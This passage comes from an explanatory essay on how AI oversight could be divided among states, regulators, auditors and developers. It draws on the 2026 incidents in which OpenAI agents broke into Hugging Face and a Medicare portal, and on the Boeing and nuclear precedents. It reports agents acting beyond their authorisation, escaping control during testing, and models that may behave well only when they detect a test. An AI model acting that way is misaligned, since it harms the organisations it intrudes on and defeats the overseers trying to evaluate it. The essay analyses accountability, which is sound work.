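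Limits on dangerous uses would therefore have to bind the government as well as developers. AI agents can leave detailed records of what they do, which might make an illegal order to an agent easier to prove than one spoken to a loyal official. These records would help only if a court or legislature could see them and the officials involved could not delete them.

### The federal push to override state laws

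State governments can act when the federal government does not, and for a year the Trump administration has tried to stop them. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, required the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law would override state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflicted.

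Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replies that neither the president nor the FTC can erase state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's measures was a statute. The president can use an executive order to direct government lawyers to sue a state, but a judge decides the case.

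Pressure can still work without a court ruling, as it may have in Colorado. In February the White House told the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, which suggests that Republican voters did not mind his disagreement with the White House.

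### The FTC's inquiry and California's lawsuit

The FTC is also investigating the developers. In mid-October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It intends to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone.

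This is a stronger form of oversight than the White House accord, because the companies cannot decline. But Ferguson also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as aimed more at American leadership in the industry than at regulation. If he closed the case, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the evidence was weak or the White House had lost interest.

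A state attorney general does not depend on the president's approval. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. He claims the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, which broadly means an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

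California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. If the number is right, a state with the power to sue learned what months of voluntary disclosure had not revealed. Even with that power, the state did not get OpenAI's full cooperation. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

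OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. It says it has published detailed reports on the incidents, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested the allegations, and a judge may doubt that a risk to power grids and hospitals is enough to prove a nuisance. A court could reasonably ask why California sued only one company, though other developers' failures would not excuse OpenAI's.

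State officials have political motives too. Bonta is an elected Democrat, and many people expect California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to run for president. But officials in both parties are concerned about OpenAI. Florida's Republican attorney general has also sued the company, accusing it and Altman of putting speed and profit before users' safety. A governor or attorney general who wanted to punish a company would have to persuade a judge, who could demand evidence from both sides.

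### One national rule or many state ones

Companies argue they cannot follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a debate in December that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do it. He added that states could define AI products differently, and that compliance costs might drive small businesses out of some states. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes him as saying the real question is whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not".

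The CCIA, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimates that the federal government would gain about $600 billion by 2035 if state AI laws were overridden, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. It is therefore weak evidence for a national rule.

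The concern about small businesses is also less relevant to frontier models, because any company that can afford to train one can easily cover the expense of filing two safety reports. Fiefia's bill placed its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year, and Illinois uses a similar threshold for its mandatory audits.

A better reason for one national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state borders. Voters in Ohio have no say over California's safety limits, but they would suffer if a limit were too weak and might lose a useful product if it were too strict. Fiefia himself thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online.

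He also calls the states "laboratories of democracy", whose results Congress can learn from. State experiments work well for some parts of AI oversight. Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors while California leaves the choice to them, so Congress can then compare how much each state learns. Experiments are much less useful for catastrophic risk, because a disaster in any state may harm everyone. But a bad national rule would affect every state at once. Fiefia objects to a proposal that would block some state laws for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI".

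Butler's compromise is for Congress to adopt the strongest protections that states have developed, which would give companies a common standard without sacrificing safety. Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would partly achieve this by making federal law a minimum and letting more protective state laws stand. Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, which may not be obvious. For example, a state might require faster incident reports than Congress but weaker audits, and a developer could argue in court that it only has to follow the federal law. The minimum would be easier to apply if judges compared each duty separately. The state could then keep its stricter reporting deadline while federal rules governed audits.

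## Whether divided oversight makes anyone answer, and in time

If state officials, a federal regulator, a private auditor and the developer all share responsibility for a model, each can blame the others when something goes wrong. This is the most serious objection to dividing oversight, because its supporters want it mainly to make companies answer to someone. Several overseers may also agree too late to prevent harm.

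### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People usually blame whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson thinks both responses distort responsibility. He observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that a leader who "takes responsibility" seldom suffers much for it, and the gesture often ends the search for the people who made the mistakes. Blaming only the organisation treats its careful and careless members alike.

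Suppose a model attacks a hospital's computers a month after its release. The developer says that an auditor approved the model. The auditor says it tested what the developer supplied, and the regulator says it relied on the auditor. All of this may be true, but the hospital still has nobody to hold to account. Sharing the blame can also make a disaster more likely, because an auditor who expects a regulator to examine the model next has less reason to test it thoroughly.

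Delay is a separate problem. If three bodies must approve a release in turn and each takes 30 days, the developer waits 90 days. That may be acceptable for a new model, but it is dangerous if the developer needs the same approvals to fix an old one.

### Dividing duties without blurring them

Thompson thinks investigators can often find responsible individuals by describing a failure more narrowly. Perhaps nobody can be blamed for all the damage from a massive oil spill, but someone may have skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Executives cannot always plead ignorance, because some mistakes are so common in organisations that a competent manager should expect them and take precautions. Thompson does not conclude that fewer people should be involved.

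Even after investigators have assigned blame fairly, the harm may be far greater than anything those people did. Thompson would therefore also appoint particular people to watch for defects in how an organisation works, and hold them responsible if they neglect that job. He admits that this means "creating more hands—but with more precisely defined responsibilities".

Thompson's main example is the commission that Congress created after the attacks of September 2001. It chose not to blame individuals, and one of its leaders later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. The commission wrote in its report that "information was not shared" but did not establish who had failed to share it. Thompson complains that a reader could not tell which jobs needed to change, so an inquiry has to find out who did what even if it punishes nobody.

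A law could divide AI oversight in the way Thompson recommends. The developer would answer for handing over complete records, the auditor for its choice of tests, and the regulator for allowing a release. After the attack on the hospital, investigators could check whether the developer withheld a record, whether the auditor left out an obvious test, and whether the regulator ignored a warning. Several of them might be at fault, and one's failure would not excuse another's.

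But precise duties can leave gaps between them. In 2025, 64 specialists assessed how well Australian law dealt with five threats from AI, and most found it inadequate for all five. The report's lead author, Greg Sadler, accepted that existing regulators could handle AI in medical devices and aviation, but said nobody was in charge of the broader risks from general-purpose models, according to the EIN Presswire press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). A divided system therefore needs one body with a duty to cover the risks that the others' duties leave out.

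### Why separate evidence matters more than extra overseers

Suppose three bodies each catch 70 per cent of dangerous decisions, any one of them can block a decision, and their errors are unrelated. Together they miss 2.7 per cent (0.3³ = 0.027). Extra overseers help less when they rely on the same evidence, because they are then more likely to miss the same decisions.

Now suppose that in half of all cases the three rely on the same evidence from the company, so that they all catch the danger or all miss it. They then miss about 16 per cent, six times as many:

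0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.1635

Each body also wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe decisions. The table assumes that these false alarms are unrelated.

| Arrangement | Dangerous decisions missed | Safe decisions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 30% | 10% |
| Two bodies, always with separate evidence | 9% | 19% |
| Three bodies, always with separate evidence | 2.7% | 27% |
| Three bodies, with the same evidence in half of cases | 16% | 27% |
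| Ten bodies, with the same evidence in half of cases | 15% | 65% |

Adding seven more bodies that share evidence hardly reduces the number of missed dangers, and it blocks most safe decisions. Two bodies that each gather their own evidence do better on both counts. A legislature with a limited budget should therefore pay for a second team to run its own tests and read the original records before it creates a third or fourth body to read the company's summary.

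These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI. Teams that gather evidence separately can also all be misled in the same way, for example if a model detects when it is being tested and behaves well each time.

### Boeing's employees as the government's inspectors

The Boeing 737 MAX nominally had two overseers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft, but it delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. One of these planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

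The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing had had information about the danger for years. In a 2012 simulator test, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS switched on by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

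Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during the aircraft's development. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries (2019) concluded that the FAA knew too little about the system to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The FAA had the legal power to refuse approval but lacked the evidence to justify doing so. Other countries' regulators had relied heavily on the American certification, so their approvals added less protection than the same number of independent reviews would have.

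Better evidence did not guarantee action either. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It told pilots how to respond and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Having several regulators helped here because each could stop flights in its own territory without waiting for the FAA.

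In 2020, Congress kept delegation but required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gave the agency a say in who could represent it, and allowed penalties for managers who interfered with those representatives. Company engineers could still contribute their knowledge, and the FAA was more likely to learn what they knew.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

American nuclear companies created a more successful form of shared oversight after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade how well its managers run it. INPO has presented the grades to the industry's chief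 executives at a private meeting, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers. Poor grades can also raise the company's insurance costs.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a public agency, oversees the plants independently of these visits. It licenses them, keeps its own inspectors at each site and can order a shutdown. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so every company had a reason to care how the worst operator performed. He also found that private pressure worked better because the companies knew the NRC could step in.

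INPO had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting them to change enough. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. The company took that criticism seriously only after a public regulator had shut the plant down.

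The two overseers could still fail together. In 2001 the NRC wanted an early inspection of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but let the owner postpone it for several weeks. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin metal lining. INPO had not caught the problem either. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the company money. The owner later admitted giving the NRC false information about earlier inspections, so the regulator had again depended on the company's own evidence.

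INPO differed from Boeing mainly in that it added a source of evidence, while Boeing's representatives often did checks in place of the FAA. INPO's inspectors also worked for the industry as a whole, not for the plant they were inspecting. The absence of another accident like Three Mile Island is weaker evidence of INPO's effect, because companies also improved their equipment and training after 1979.

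AI developers would find it harder to copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Most electricity companies had local monopolies when they founded it, so they lost little by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. But they share some of the nuclear industry's worry about being blamed for one another's accidents. After OpenAI's disclosures, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had entered real organisations' systems.

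OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to launch an industry standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would define how developers report incidents, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). It would resemble INPO, the US nuclear industry's own standards body, but without an American regulator that inspects the same companies and can shut them down.

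### Who noticed the OpenAI incidents, and who was told

The incidents of 2026 tested existing institutions. The table covers events at Hugging Face and at a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned or acted | Power over OpenAI at that point |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic but missed its wider significance | OpenAI could stop its own tests |
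| 18 June | An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal, and neither OpenAI nor the agency noticed | Nobody knew enough to use any |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | It could go to the police or to court |
| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI could contain them |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach | OpenAI alone knew |
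| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research published their investigations of the Hugging Face attack | They could publish but not give orders |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | The agency could ask questions |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | Neither regulated AI developers |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute had learned of the breach | The institute could only advise |
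| 21 September | A UN scientific panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack | It could recommend changes |
| 24 September | Australia announced a taskforce and a forensic investigation | Officials could refer the case to the police |
| October | The FTC demanded records, and the EU confirmed an investigation | Both had legal powers to obtain information |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | A judge could order changes |

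Outsiders noticed some of the intrusions before OpenAI did. Hugging Face announced its breach four days before OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents. According to Görgen, Transluce found that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which OpenAI had missed. Transluce had no power to give orders, but it provided a separate source of evidence, which the calculation suggests is the most valuable contribution.

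OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself, during a review of billions of agent runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails released by the Australian government. OpenAI recorded the breach internally about 55 days after it happened, and emailed Services Australia 29 days after that. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI therefore caused most of the delay after anyone knew about the breach, though the government added to it.

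OpenAI's email went to a public inbox for security tips that staff checked once a day, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting. In the meantime, on 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such misbehaviour, with six examples. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the Medicare case was not among them. The framework has a "Slow Track" for cases that affect other organisations.

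OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking first is reasonable, because a false alarm can waste a security team's time. But Services Australia confirmed in September that its portal still had the flaw, so anyone else who found it while OpenAI was checking could have used it too. OpenAI later admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

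### Who could make OpenAI answer

The Medicare breach did little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor. But the breach showed how several institutions could deal with the same event without any of them holding OpenAI to account.

Officials considered whether someone had committed a crime, but the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported one, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary of press reports. The summary also says that OpenAI broke no current law, but the absence of a police case does not establish that. Australia prohibits computer intrusions, but those laws may be hard to apply when no person intended the intrusion.

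The AI Safety Institute could not fill the gap. According to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, the government had set up the institute as an adviser with A$30 million and no statutory powers, and left existing regulators to enforce general laws. Sadler had warned about this gap ten months before the breach.

The taskforce that reviewed the incident included Services Australia, the agency that had failed to detect it. The agency's staff knew the portal best, but they also had a reason to play down their own mistakes. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the review's findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the review identified who had made the important decisions, the weakness Thompson found in the September 2001 inquiry.

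Parliament obtained more information on 23 November, when the minister responsible for Services Australia released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Much of the detailed timeline is public because a senator outside the taskforce could ask for documents. Albanese and Sam Altman had also each given some account. Altman reportedly told Albanese that OpenAI's procedures "were not up to scratch here". By Bovens's test, OpenAI had explained itself to a government, but it faced no legal consequence in Australia.

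Australia plans a regulator that could penalise developers for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The review also suggested making it a crime for a company to take no reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. Prosecutors would then not have to prove which employee knew about the danger, which directly addresses the problem of many hands. Thompson would still want to know who had neglected those steps, since shareholders might pay for managers' mistakes.

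Developers that report promptly are likely to receive some protection from penalties. This is sensible, because a company that expects punishment has a reason not to report. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no new duty and set no date for one. The government intends to legislate in 2027.

American authorities had more power, but they used it late. The FTC issued its demands about three months after Hugging Face's announcement, and California filed its lawsuit a month later. Until then, the main protection was OpenAI's own decisions to contain its agents and pause some training. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned managers, months before the Hugging Face attack, that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing. The managers reportedly replied that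 tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If that is right, the employees saw the danger in time but had no authority to stop the tests.

### Naming the person who decides

*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, is mainly about that lack of authority. The first of its three proposed remedies is to name a person responsible for each consequential decision.

Before acting, a developer would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still reverse it. It would add the result later. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary naming the person who decided. Objectors' names would stay private so that a junior employee could object without risking a promotion.

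The rule would cover decisions made well before a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a written purpose and an expiry date, because an agent can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved to another job.

This remedy fits the Medicare case well. It would have required OpenAI to name the person who decided in August not to notify Australia yet, and to record the reason. That person might have made the same decision, but would have known that a supervisor could question it.

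Naming people can also make them too cautious. A surgeon whose death rate is public may refuse the sickest patients, and an engineer might choose the option that is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge how someone made a decision instead of how it turned out. A manager who answered a warning in writing and gave good reasons would have a defence even if the model later caused harm.

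### A supervisor who can stop a system

Under the second remedy, outside supervisors working inside each developer would have more authority than today's embedded evaluators. They would raise a concern with a senior manager, then the board, and finally an independent body, with a deadline at each stage. One supervisor, who would not report to the chief executive, could stop a short list of actions: starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting agents work outside a test environment. Developers would pay the supervisors through a shared fund, so none would pay its own directly.

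Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow this approach from banking, where supervisors usually rely on questions and warnings because banks know an order may follow. The approach can still fail. Switzerland's financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The proposal would therefore require supervisors to record decisions not to act, and someone else would review them.

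A supervisor with this authority might have stopped OpenAI's tests in May, when engineers first saw the unauthorised traffic. But the engineers did not understand what it meant. The supervisor would have needed to see the traffic, recognise its importance and be willing to interrupt expensive work on incomplete evidence.

### Publishing how long building and checking take

The last remedy would show whether developers are building models faster than anyone can check them. For each new generation of models, a developer would publish how long it took to build them and how long an independent team took to complete a predefined review. The developer would also announce in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next major step.

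Suppose a developer builds a new model every 60 days, and one team needs 90 days to review each. The first review ends 90 days after the model is ready, and the delay grows by 30 days with each new model. The fourth review ends 180 days after its model is ready, by which time the developer has built three more. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". More reviewers could reduce it, but if some checks cannot be hurried, the developer has to slow down or build on models that nobody has finished examining.

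A review's length does not establish its quality, so the two times alone are weak evidence about safety. Publishing them also would not have revealed the 29 days that passed before OpenAI told Australia about the breach. To reveal that delay, a developer would have to publish how long it took to get from the first warning sign to a full assessment, and from there to notifying those affected. Rosenbacke and colleagues estimate that OpenAI took about two months to recognise the importance of what its engineers had seen in May, and suggest recording such delays.

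### What remains untested

On its own, a developer could begin publishing its decision-makers' names and the two times. Giving an outside body the authority to stop a system would require a contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting oversight would need a law. The independent body they propose does not yet exist. A contract could also fail when it was needed, because a developer facing an expensive stop might withdraw or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that customers, insurers and cloud providers would refuse to deal with such a developer, but those businesses would have to give up a valuable product or client.

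The stops would take effect only after enough developers had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind the rest. This removes one reason to refuse, but it also lets each company delay by saying it will sign when the others do. Nobody yet knows how many signatures would be enough, or how often a supervisor would stop safe work by mistake.

The evidence for the remedies is mostly historical. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected 50 older practices, such as referees and quarantine, and found that almost all began with one party adopting a single rule. They include failures such as the 737 MAX, and describe the practices as principles rather than proof. But they chose the examples themselves, and we can learn little from a list of famous institutions about how many similar rules disappeared without achieving anything. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for reviewing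 decisions in the way they recommend.

A developer could test part of the idea at little expense by letting an outsider order an unannounced stop during an ordinary training run and publishing how long its staff took to obey. The drill would show whether the people with the authority could find the right engineers and whether the system stopped completely, but not whether the company would obey the same order a week before a major release.
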